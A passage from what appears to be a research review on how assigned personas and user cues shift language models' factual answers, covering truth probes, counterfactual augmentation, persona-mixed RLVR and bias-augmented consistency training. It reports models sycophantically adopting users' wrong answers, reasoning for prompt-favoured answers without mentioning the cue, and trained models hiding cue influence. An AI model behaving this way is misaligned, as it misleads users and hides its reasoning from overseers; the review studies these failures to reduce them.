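| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
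| New probe, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A probe can do well in the first column just by detecting the persona prompt. Some probes fall below chance when both answers follow the same persona prompt, and the last column suggests why. In that test, the model might be told to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is right but in the wrong format, with "[11]". Most of the older probes gave a higher score to the answer that followed the instruction.

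The plain-text probe resembles the one Sturgeon and colleagues used on the same model, so its poor scores are a concern. The choice of layer may explain them. Von Klinski and colleagues' selection method usually picked a middle layer, and Sturgeon and colleagues had also found that their probe failed on chat text in the middle layers.

A probe's bias toward answers that follow instructions casts less doubt on the finding that role-play is shallow. Under a persona prompt, the persona's falsehood is the answer that follows instructions, so a biased probe should exaggerate any change of belief. Sturgeon and colleagues still found little change after fine-tuning. The bias could, however, account for some of the larger shift after character training.

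The new probe was trained on simple facts and on examples in which the system prompt demanded wrong answers. Each answer was labelled by whether it was correct, which separates correctness from compliance with the prompt. The probe's success shows that a model playing a flat-earther still carries the information needed to tell its default belief from its persona's claim. However, the probe reads the activations after an answer is present, so it shows that the model can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, but not that it had worked out the right answer before answering in character.

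A probe can score poorly even when the true answer can still be read from the model's activations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which a model should report a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true answer is always the answer the model should give, so a probe fitted only on those cases can't tell the two apart. On a model trained to play the game, such a probe scored 0.006 with rivals, while a probe fitted on both cases scored 1.000 on the same activations. The secret was in the prompt, so the better probe may have been reading a stored copy. Jayabahu also found that refitting a probe for each prompt can create apparent differences. On the same trials with rivals, a refitted probe scored 0.080 and a fixed one 0.986. The 0.20 shift after character training also came from a retrained probe, so it warrants caution.

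A probe that works for personas may not work for user cues. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 when Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The probes did about as badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe trained on all of these cases together did well, so the failures again came from the probes rather than from information missing in the model.

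Longer conversations provide the best evidence against a fixed inner judgment. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed a conversation in which a model praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. They had fitted their probe partly on prompts that asked for opposite answers, so that its readings wouldn't simply reflect the instructions. By the end of the conversation, the probe's readings on questions about chakras had reversed, and Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on them fell from 78% to 0%. On general questions, the readings stayed roughly stable and accuracy fell from 99% to 95%.

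When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings flipped with the side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows, which seems right, since knowledge shouldn't reverse with every turn. But it also means that even a fairly careful probe can track the role rather than what the model knows. The probe that worked best for von Klinski and colleagues has been tested only on single questions, so it might also fail in a scripted argument like this one.

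Training has the best chance of working when a persona in a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned well. The right judgment seems to remain available, so training can focus on getting the model to express it, perhaps by using the model's own internal state as a target. When character training instills the persona, facts may need to be protected during that training, before the model's judgment shifts. The accuracy drops found in 2023 could be a different problem. The personas that von Klinski and colleagues tested clearly required a false answer, and they kept only questions that the models answered correctly by default and wrongly in character. A religious persona doesn't require errors in chemistry, so when the 2023 models made such errors, there may have been no right answer to recover.

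## Does training on many personas with known right answers work?

The most direct way to stop a persona from changing a model's judgments is to train the model on questions with known answers while varying the persona. This worked fairly well in the main experiment of this kind, which used maths problems. A small model's accuracy under the least favourable of 16 new personas rose from 29% to 41%, and the model stayed in persona slightly better. But the result depended heavily on the training method. When the same model learned by imitating written solutions, its accuracy varied less between personas but fell under most of them.

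Luz de Araujo and colleagues proposed prompt changes to counter the effects of irrelevant persona details. These would take less work than changing the model, but they worked only on the largest, most capable models.

### Changing only what should not matter

The idea comes from research on gender bias. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same person. Such a program should link "he" to "the doctor" in "The doctor ran because he is late", and should link "she" just as strongly if "she" replaces "he". The programs they tested linked "he" more strongly to jobs such as engineer and banker, and "she" more strongly to jobs such as nurse.

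Their remedy was counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each training example in which only an irrelevant feature changes and the right answer stays the same. If D is a set of examples (x, y), each an input with its right answer, and c is a function that makes the change, the new training set is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) in D}.

Here, the function c swapped gendered words using a list of pairs such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen". It made a few exceptions, such as leaving "Queen Elizabeth" unchanged, and used grammar to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". Adding the swapped copies cut the measured bias of one program by 66% and barely changed its score on the original task (67.2 before, 67.4 after). A second program gave similar results. But when Lu and colleagues also removed gender from the second program's word representations after training, they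 overcorrected and the program favoured "she".

For personas, c would replace "You are a physicist" with "You are a five-year-old" and keep the verdict. Suppose a training set has 200 claims, half true, and most of the true ones happen to appear with the physicist. The table shows how often each verdict is correct before and after pairing every claim with both personas.

| Persona | "True", before | "False", before | "True", after | "False", after |
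|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Five-year-old | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Before the pairing, a model could get 80% of the answers right by looking at the persona and ignoring the claim. Afterwards, this shortcut does no better than guessing, so the model has to use the claim. This holds for any mix of true and false claims. If 70% of them were true, 70% would be true under each persona, so knowing the persona still wouldn't help predict the answer. In symbols, P(y | p) = P(y) for every answer y and persona p.

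These counts cover only the new examples. Further training also has to override associations the model has already learned, and balanced counts don't guarantee this.

Changing only one feature of an example can also be hard. In Spanish, "el ingeniero experto" becomes "la ingeniera experta" when the engineer is a woman, so changing only the noun produces bad grammar. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a system that makes the other changes the sentence needs. Across four languages, it reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average. Personas are easy to swap in a prompt, but the response may have to change too. An answer in a physicist's voice doesn't suit a five-year-old, so the trainer has to rewrite it for each persona, use a neutral answer for all of them, or find a method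 that doesn't need a written answer.

Word lists also don't help with words that aren't on them, as Tokpo and Calders (2023) point out in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*. A model might similarly learn to disregard the personas it saw in training but still change its judgments under new ones, so a fair test has to use personas that weren't in the training set.

### Changing only what should matter

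The opposite approach keeps the irrelevant features and changes the right answer. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Each edited review was still about the same kind of film, so genre no longer helped predict whether the reviewer liked the film. A neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of edited ones. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of original reviews and 92.0% of edited ones correctly.

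The equivalent for personas would be to keep the five-year-old persona and change the claim from "The Moon makes its own light" to "The Moon reflects sunlight". A training set that pairs every persona with both claims would cover both approaches.

Training on edited examples can backfire if the edits are too much alike. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models on examples in which people had changed the right answer by inserting words. When the answer depended on a replaced word instead, these models scored 67.8%, compared with 75.2% for models trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Joshi and He explain that a model can learn to ignore a relevant feature if the edits never change it. Models trained on a wider variety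 of edits did better on a new dataset.

Joshi and He studied edits that change the right answer, so their result doesn't apply directly to personas. It does suggest that the variety of personas may matter more than how many there are. Training on ten very different personas might do more than training on a hundred professions to keep a model's factual judgments correct when it is told to be a flat-earther.

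### Users who state an opinion

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, applied the same principle to the user's stated opinion. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each training prompt, a fictional user introduced themselves and agreed or disagreed with the claim. The researchers chose the opinion at random, so on average it was unrelated to the right answer.

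Before training each model, the researchers removed the user's introduction and opinion from 100,000 prompts, checked whether the model could judge each claim without them, and discarded every example it got wrong. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the right answer will seem to agree with the user half the time for no reason, and the model may learn to answer at random. A 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after training without this filter, but was almost perfect on the main test when trained with it.

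Wei and colleagues trained four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM model and tested them before and after on 2,500 obviously wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, the three larger models rejected nearly all the sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when a user described as a mathematics professor agreed with them. After training, these three models rejected nearly all the sums in both cases, even though the new training data contained no arithmetic. All four models also repeated the user's view less often, by 4.7% to 10.0%, on questions with no right answer, such as political ones. Their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, perhaps because the researchers had mixed some ordinary training data with the new examples.

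The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and accepted every false sum. It had judged the original claims little better than chance, so the filter had probably kept many of its lucky guesses. Training some models for longer didn't help either, because their sycophancy on the questions with no right answer began to creep back up after about 1,000 steps.

All the sums in the test were false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have got a perfect score. The training data included true claims, which should discourage this, but the test can't rule it out. Wei and colleagues left out correct sums because the models, especially the smaller ones, couldn't reliably recognise them even when the user gave no opinion.

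The fictional users in the training data also varied little. They had different names, ages and universities, but all were professors with PhDs in linguistics. The training therefore taught the models to disregard the user's opinion but did little to teach them to disregard the user's identity, which is the cue that changed accuracy in the later models Akpinar and colleagues tested.

### Rewarding right answers under many personas

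Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, trained and tested a model with assigned personas. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. Their version, PerMix-RLVR, adds a persona to every training prompt:

1. Take a problem and its known answer from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.
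2. Choose one of 25 personas at random and put it in the system prompt.
3. Have the model write eight responses.
4. Give each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not.
5. Adjust the model so that responses with better rewards than the rest of the group become more probable, without moving too far from the original model.

This avoids having to choose a voice for the training answers, because the model writes them itself. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct response in a child's voice gets the same reward as one in a professor's.

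The training personas included a chemist, an airline pilot, a caring grandmother, a conspiracy theorist and Harry Potter. The 16 test personas were new and covered technical experts, levels of education, character traits and jobs. They included a kindergartener, a carpenter and someone "dumb and lazy". Some closely resembled training personas, which also included an elementary school student and a retired professor. Most prompts in both sets also told the model to solve problems in a particular way. The test therefore shows whether the training extends to new personas of a familiar kind, but not whether it extends to very different ones.

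The starting model was Llama 3.1 8B. The most informative test was MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems that are generally harder than the ones used in training. Oh and colleagues measured how much accuracy depended on the persona with a persona stability score (PSS):

PSS(m, d) = min over p of a(m, p, d) / max over p of a(m, p, d),

where a(m, p, d) is the accuracy of model m under persona p on dataset d. If a model scores 30% under its worst persona and 50% under its best, its PSS is 0.6. A PSS of 1 means that accuracy is the same under every persona, though not necessarily that the verdicts are.

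### Are models trained with RLVR already more stable?

Before training their own model, Oh and colleagues compared 12 public models from three families on MATH500.

| Family | Number of models | Range of sizes (parameters) | Range of PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 5 | 0.6 to 32 billion | 0.88 to 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 1 to 27 billion | 0.50 to 0.92 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 1 to 70 billion | 0.50 to 0.93 |

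They suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made the Qwen models more stable. Qwen3's developers used RLVR on the 32-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones to imitate larger Qwen models. Gemma's training used a mixture of rewards, and Llama's didn't include RLVR.

However, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the families differ in many other ways. For example, the Qwen models are better at maths. Under most personas, Qwen3 8B solved about 80% of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B about 44%. A model that solves most problems under every persona has less room for its accuracy to vary. The largest Llama model was also more stable than the smallest Qwen, and on AIME 2024, a harder maths competition, it was slightly more stable than Qwen3 32B (0.71 compared with 0.67). The comparison is therefore weak evidence about RLVR, though it is a good reason to run a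 controlled experiment.

### Why a reward might even out the personas

Oh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why RLVR should help. The training balances two aims, getting answers right and staying close to the original model. A setting called β controls how strongly it holds the model back. The ideal result is

π*(y | x, p) ∝ π_ref(y | x, p) · e^(V/β).

π_ref is the probability that the original model gives response y to question x under persona p, π* is the probability after training, and V is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, k = e^(1/β), and then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1.

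Although the reward takes no account of style, it changes which styles the model uses. If a style s leads to the right answer with probability μ(s, x), training multiplies the weight of that style by

1 + (k − 1) · μ(s, x).

A style that never produces the right answer gets a factor of 1, and one that always does gets a factor of k. In this sense, RLVR filters out styles that reason badly. For example, a childlike style that refuses to count past ten would become less common relative to one that counts carefully.

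The same reasoning predicts accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly with probability μ under some persona before training, its accuracy afterwards will be

α(μ) = kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by k. Suppose k = 9 and the model is initially right half the time as a carpenter and a quarter of the time as a kindergartener. Training raises the carpenter's odds from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90% accuracy, and the kindergartener's from 1:3 to 3:1, or 75%. The PSS rises from 0.5 to 0.83. For any k above 1, the weaker persona gains proportionally more, because α(μ)/μ falls as μ rises.

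Plain RLVR applies this filter only to the styles the model uses without a persona, so a persona may later bring out a style that the training never filtered. Mixing personas into the training filters more of these styles.

The argument has gaps. If the model never gets a question right under a persona, there is no correct response to reward, so nothing improves. The result holds for each question separately but can fail for a whole dataset. Suppose a carpenter persona always solves geometry problems and always refuses algebra, while a teacher persona has a 50% chance on every problem. On an equal mix of the two subjects, both score 50%, so the PSS is 1. With k = 9, the teacher rises to 90% but the carpenter stays at 50%, and the PSS falls to 0.56.

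The account of styles also assumes that a persona affects reasoning only through style, which Oh and colleagues describe as a simplification. If a model reasons "a five-year-old would not know this", the persona has changed more than its style. The formula for accuracy doesn't need this assumption, but the formula describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach.

### What did mixing in personas add?

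To separate the effect of the personas from that of the training method, Oh and colleagues trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500 across the 16 test personas, along with the PSS. The last column gives a persona fidelity score, from 1 to 5, from the role-playing benchmark PersonaGym.

| Training | Mean accuracy | Worst persona | Best persona | PSS | Persona consistency |
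|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.5 | 28.6 | 46.0 | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Fine-tuning, no personas | 34.6 | 30.3 | 37.2 | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Fine-tuning, mixed personas, reference answers | 34.2 | 33.0 | 35.3 | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| Fine-tuning, mixed personas, in-character answers | 37.4 | 24.8 | 41.2 | 0.591 | 3.31 |
| Plain RLVR | 46.8 | 34.0 | 49.6 | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RLVR with mixed personas | 47.1 | 41.0 | 48.6 | 0.818 | 3.41 |

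Plain RLVR improved the model's maths under both its best and worst personas. Adding personas to the training raised the worst score by another 7 points, lowered the best by 1 and left the mean almost unchanged. The benefit went almost entirely to the personas that had been doing badly, as it should with a method for persona invariance.

The PSS values are reported to three decimal places but are less certain than that. The original model has a PSS of 0.619 in this experiment but 0.715 in the comparison of public models, even though both used MATH500 and the same 16 personas. So differences of less than about 0.1 between methods may mean little. The improvement of 0.143 from plain to persona-mixed RLVR is larger than that, but not by much.

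Fine-tuning on reference answers with mixed personas produced the highest PSS, but mean accuracy fell from 42.5% to 34.2%. The persona mix did not cause the loss, since fine-tuning on the same answers without personas lowered accuracy almost as much, to 34.6%. The likely cause is the reference answers, which may have taught the model a less effective way of working through problems than its own. Accuracy also fell on new problems from GSM8K, the source of those answers. Imitation isn't always this harmful, since the model averaged 45.7% on MATH500 after imitating solutions written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, also without personas.

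The third version was fine-tuned on reference answers that GPT-5-mini had rewritten to suit each persona. This training data comes closest to the ideal of giving the same verdict in different voices. It made the model better at staying in character and lowered its mean accuracy less. But the model's PSS was slightly lower than the original model's, and its accuracy under the worst persona fell to 24.8%. Evidently, training a model on correct answers written in character isn't enough to make it equally accurate across personas. The neutral reference answers may have produced a higher PSS by teaching the model to ignore its persona, which would also explain the lower persona consistency.

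Oh and colleagues also trained the small model to imitate solutions that larger models wrote with and without a persona. The table shows how this affected the small model's PSS on MATH500.

| Model that wrote the solutions | PSS, no personas | PSS, mixed personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.764 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.720 | 0.728 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.656 | 0.452 |

Personas helped with one teacher, made almost no difference with another and did considerable harm with the third. Perhaps some of the teachers made more mistakes in character, which the small model then copied. RLVR avoids this because a wrong answer earns no reward, however convincing the character. Still, the model that learned from Qwen3 32B was about as stable as the one trained with persona-mixed RLVR, and only slightly less accurate on average (45.5% compared with 47.1%). A good teacher might do just as well if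 stability were the only aim, but persona-mixed RLVR didn't need a teacher and led to better role-playing.

### Did the model stay in character?

Persona consistency measures whether a model keeps to its assigned identity when asked about it. Plain RLVR lowered the score slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06, while persona-mixed RLVR raised it to 3.41. So making verdicts more stable doesn't have to make a model worse at playing a role.

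The size of the improvement is uncertain. Two language models judged the responses for 16 personas, so each score seems to be an average of only 32 ratings. If so, the gain over the original model totals 7 points across those 32 ratings. The average of all five PersonaGym measures rose only from 2.76 to 2.87. The score for using the persona's typical way of speaking fell from 2.44 to 2.13 with plain RLVR and was 2.44 with persona-mixed RLVR.

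The reward didn't encourage role-playing, so it is surprising that fidelity improved. The model may have had little reason to drop the character because it practised answering in character and earned rewards for some of those answers. Oh and colleagues say their mathematical argument doesn't predict this result, because it covers only tasks where the right answer is the same for every persona.

They illustrate the differences with one problem, in which a model playing a kindergartener has to find the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), which is 3√13.

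- The original model gave no answer, explaining that "My teacher only taught me numbers 1 to 10".
- After fine-tuning without personas, the model solved the problem correctly but showed no trace of the kindergartener.
- After plain RLVR, it began in character and worked its way to √117, but said that this couldn't be simplified.
- After persona-mixed RLVR, it said that it wasn't good at this kind of maths, got help from an imaginary friend and reached 3√13.

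The imaginary friend is a neat way to combine a child's voice with knowledge a child wouldn't have. This example shows that a persona's apparent ignorance doesn't have to determine the final answer, but one example can't establish how often the model does this.

A language model also judged which of two public models sounded more like a kindergartener while solving maths problems. It chose Llama 3.1 8B in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen3 32B in 33.0%, and the rest were ties. Oh and colleagues take this as a sign that RLVR weakens role-playing, but the two models also differ in size, developer and most of their training. The small drop in persona consistency after plain RLVR is better evidence, because both versions started from the same model.

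### Code and harder problems

The same models also attempted programming problems from LiveCodeBench, although their extra training had covered only maths. On the easy problems, plain RLVR lowered the PSS from 0.741 to 0.721, while persona-mixed RLVR raised it to 0.767. Both versions solved 26.4% of the problems on average, compared with 25.4% for the original model. The gain in stability was much smaller than in maths. Some versions that had imitated a larger model reached a PSS of 0.81.

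On medium problems, persona-mixed RLVR had a better PSS than the original model (0.355 compared with 0.167), but plain RLVR had the best, at 0.400. These figures are weak evidence about stability because none of the three models solved more than 4% of the problems under any persona, and with scores this low, one or two extra solutions can change the PSS a great deal. On hard problems, each model solved nothing under at least one persona, so every PSS was 0.

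Results on AIME 2024 were also poor. Persona-mixed RLVR had a lower PSS than plain RLVR (0.200 compared with 0.250) and a lower mean accuracy (3.8% compared with 5.8%), though with only 30 problems, the accuracy difference is less than one problem. Oh and colleagues sensibly recommend reading the PSS together with the worst, best and mean accuracy, but no statistic can measure stability well when a model gets almost every problem wrong. The main evidence for persona-mixed RLVR comes from MATH500, where the original model's accuracy was neither nearly perfect nor very low.

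### Would it work for facts outside mathematics?

Oh and colleagues trained one fairly small model on one kind of problem, and they updated only a small set of added weights. The experiment doesn't show how much a larger model would gain. Larger models in the public comparison were usually more stable to begin with, so they may have less to gain.

Maths also differs from factual recall. A model can calculate the distance between two points, but it can't work out which river flows through the Iron Gate if it never learned it. If it does know, an automatic check could reward "the Danube" under any persona, and the method might well carry over. Yes-or-no questions are less suitable because a guess is right half the time, so training would reinforce many responses not based on knowledge. The filter Wei and colleagues used could help by limiting training to facts the model gets right without a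 persona.

Personas that require a false answer would probably be even harder. None of the personas in this experiment had to deny the right answer to a maths problem to stay in character, whereas a flat-earther has to deny that the Earth is round. If the model always answers as a flat-earther would during training, it will never produce a correct response to reward, even if it still represents the truth internally. A trainer might have to start with some written examples in which the flat-earther keeps the voice but gives the right answer.

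The reward covers only the final answer, so it also wouldn't correct the lapses in following instructions that Ji and colleagues found in models given a role.

The need for an answer key is harder to avoid. Keys exist for school maths, trivia and exam questions, but not for most of what people ask. Writing one for every subject a persona might discuss would be expensive, and the model would be trained on any mistakes in it. When there is no key, a trainer can train the model to give the same answer with a persona as it gives without one.

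## How does bias-augmented consistency training work?

In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the trainer records how a model answers a question, adds something to the prompt that the model should ignore, and trains the model to give the recorded response anyway. This doesn't require an answer key. In the first experiment, BCT nearly stopped GPT-3.5 from following wrong answers suggested by the user. It also made the model less susceptible to most of the other cues tested, which the training hadn't covered.

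None of the cues in that experiment was a persona, and nobody seems to have published a test of BCT that assigns personas in the system prompt and checks factual answers. BCT would probably make a model's factual judgments more stable across personas, but in its basic form it would also train the model to drop the persona's voice.

### The algorithm

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced BCT to reduce biased reasoning, in which a model argues for whatever answer the prompt favours without mentioning the prompt's influence. For example, GPT-3.5 normally reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured the opposite answer, it argued that oil can break down and increase them. BCT trains the model to give its first argument in response to the second prompt:

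1. Give the model a multiple-choice question with no cue (the clean prompt) and record its response, including any reasoning.
2. Pick one of the answer options at random.
3. Add a cue that favours this option, such as "I think the answer is B", to make the wrapped prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the response from step 1 to the wrapped prompt.
5. Mix in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own responses, so that it doesn't get worse at following instructions.

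Write x for the clean prompt, w for the wrapped prompt and y for the recorded response. Let π₀ be the original model and π the model in training. Each pair adds a penalty of −log π(y | w), which shrinks as the recorded response becomes more probable. Averaged over all the responses the original model might have given, the penalty is

H(π₀(· | x)) + KL(π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | w)).

The first term measures how varied the original model's responses are, and training can't change it. The second measures how far the new model's responses to the wrapped prompt differ from the original model's responses to the clean one. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the ideal result is a model that responds to the wrapped prompt exactly as if the cue were absent, in wording as well as verdict. That is what the trainer wants when the cue is a stray hint, but it is too strict for a persona,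 which should be able to change the wording but not the verdict.

### Why the cue points to a random answer

When a question has four options, a cue toward a randomly chosen option matches the recorded answer a quarter of the time, whatever that answer is, so the model does best by ignoring the cue.

Suppose instead that the cue always pointed to a wrong answer, and that the model got 80% of the clean questions right. If its mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong options, the recorded answer would match the cue only about 7% of the time. The model could then learn that the user's suggestions are probably wrong and start rejecting correct ones. Chua and colleagues wanted the model's reasoning to be "uncorrelated from the bias, not anti-correlated".

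BCT also doesn't need an answer key, because the cue's answer is chosen at random and the response comes from the model. This is its main advantage over rewarding correct answers. One variant of the cue, in which the user doubts the correct answer, did use a key, but the method doesn't depend on it.

The disadvantage is that BCT trains the model on its wrong responses as well as its right ones. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, it got 91% of the questions right on the easiest training set but only 59% on the hardest.

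### The experiment on GPT-3.5

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 pairs, half with step-by-step reasoning and half with only an answer, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions. The only biasing cue in training was a user suggesting an answer. They ran the training eight times and averaged the results. As a control, they trained other copies of the model on prompts without the cue, paired with the model's own responses to them, to see how much of any improvement came from the extra training alone.

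The tests covered nine cues and used different sets of questions from training. For most cues, the measure was the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often the model picks a particular wrong option when the cue favours it than when there is no cue. For example, GPT-3.5 picked that option 12.5% of the time without a cue and 35.5% of the time when the user suggested it, so the rate was 23 percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, the measure was how often the model changed its answer.

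| Cue | Original model (%) | Control (%) | BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| The conversation already contains a wrong answer from the model | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An earlier example gives the same question a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
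| A black square marks the right answers in examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Examples suggest judging a bet by its outcome rather than its odds | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| The prompt includes an irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Two responses to compare appear in a different order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT removed nearly all of the bias on the trained cue. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 48% to 59%, about the same as its accuracy without the cue. On the other eight cues, average bias fell from 43% to 27%. Further training on the model's own responses, which was the control, accounts for 5 of those 16 points, so most of the improvement came from the wrapped prompts.

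BCT did little to reduce the influence of two cues. The order of the options changed the model's answer 51% of the time before training and 49% afterwards. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no extra text for the model to learn to ignore. An argument for a wrong answer still persuaded the model 59% of the time, down from 67%. The other cues probably work by drawing attention to an option, whereas an argument also gives the model faulty reasoning to copy.

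BCT worked better when the cues varied. The researchers had GPT-4 write 64 versions of the user's suggestion, and they put it in different places in the prompt. With a single version, BCT reduced bias from the untrained cues by only 20%, compared with 37% in the main experiment. The number of pairs mattered less, as just 2,000 pairs among 100,000 training examples still gave a 34% reduction. Training on responses without reasoning still reduced bias by 30% when the model later reasoned step by step.

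BCT didn't make the model more consistent in general. When Chua and colleagues rephrased test questions without changing their meaning, the trained model's answers varied slightly more than the original model's. Some effects of personas, such as those of a name or a favourite colour, seem to come from a general sensitivity to wording, so training on user suggestions probably wouldn't fix them.

### Side effects and later results

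The training had little effect on the model's general abilities. Its accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about as much as the control's, and its score on a benchmark of general instruction following rose from 8.35 to 8.41 out of 10. But the trained model evidently sometimes ignores misleading text when it shouldn't. Its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on unusual tasks that require it to repeat a user's mistakes, which someone might legitimately want when, for example, quoting a text that contains errors.

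BCT has been less reliable on other models. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models using a user's suggested answer as the cue. On Gemma 2 2B, BCT removed at least three quarters of the cue's influence, but a control trained without cues produced two thirds of that reduction. On Llama 3.1 8B, the control made the model follow cues more, and BCT barely changed how the model responded to cues it had not been trained on.

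Another test measured whether the models still followed correct suggestions. On Gemma, BCT reduced the influence of correct suggestions 1.26 times as much as that of wrong ones. This happens because BCT trains the model to give the same answer it gives without the cue, even if that answer is wrong. In 144 of the 239 training cases where the cue was correct, Gemma's answer without the cue disagreed with it, so the model learned to stick with a wrong answer. This is a loss when the cue is a user's opinion, since users are sometimes right.

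Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, used BCT to train Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B to ignore arguments for a particular answer. When a cue still changed the trained models' answers, the models were less likely than before to mention it. The training responses never mention a cue, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one, so the model learns not to mention cues as well as to resist them. On GPT OSS 20B, BCT also failed to reduce the average influence of cues the model hadn't been trained to ignore, mainly because it made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer already in the conversation.

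With personas, BCT could make failures harder to spot. When a model says "I'm only five, so I don't know", the user can see why the answer is poor. After BCT, the persona might still cause a wrong answer without any sign of this in the response.

### Training the model on its own responses

In BCT, the recorded responses stay fixed throughout training. The model sees how a good response to the wrapped prompt looks, but gets no practice at correcting the mistakes it would make itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed this by having the model write its own responses to the wrapped prompt during training. The method works as follows:

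1. Make two copies of the model, a student to train and a teacher that stays fixed.
2. Give the student the wrapped prompt and let it write a response.
3. Give the teacher the clean prompt and calculate how probable it finds each token of the student's response.
4. Train the student to make tokens less probable where it rates them much higher than the teacher does.
5. Repeat with new responses from the updated student.

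For each token y_t, the difference is

δ_t = log π(y_t | earlier tokens, w) − log π₀(y_t | earlier tokens, x).

Suppose the user says that the answer is C, and the student gives "C" a probability of 50%. If the teacher, whose prompt doesn't include the suggestion, gives it 1%, then δ is log 50, or about 3.9, and training pushes the probability of "C" down. If both give it 50%, δ is zero. The teacher doesn't generate any text, so this method needs no recorded responses.

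Han and colleagues trained three models on 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice questions in which the user promoted a wrong answer. They compared on-policy training with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, as in BCT. The table shows how often each model gave the user's wrong answer and how often its answer was the same with and without the user's comment.

| Model | Training | Gave the user's wrong answer (%) | Same answer with and without the comment (%) |
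|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 16.5 | 84.3 |
| | Fine-tuning | 12.9 | 84.6 |
| | On-policy | 8.6 | 89.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | None | 18.8 | 78.4 |
| | Fine-tuning | 12.0 | 86.0 |
| | On-policy | 8.9 | 86.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 10.9 | 86.2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 8.7 | 87.6 |
| | On-policy | 6.7 | 90.3 |

On average, models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before either kind of training, 8.1% after on-policy training, and 11.2% after fine-tuning. Some of the remaining errors aren't sycophancy, since the models also chose those options about 5% to 6% of the time when the user made no comment.

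The last column measures persona invariance more closely because it counts every change of answer, not only changes towards the user's view. Fine-tuning barely improved Qwen3-8B on this measure. Even after on-policy training, about one answer in ten changed with the user's comment.

In one example, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was asked what increases the risk of lung cancer. It cited a study linking high doses of beta-carotene to lung cancer in smokers, but chose saturated fat because the prompt said that a leading expert had. The model trained on-policy cited the same study and answered correctly. As with many of the personas described earlier, the fine-tuned model had the relevant knowledge but changed its answer to suit the prompt.

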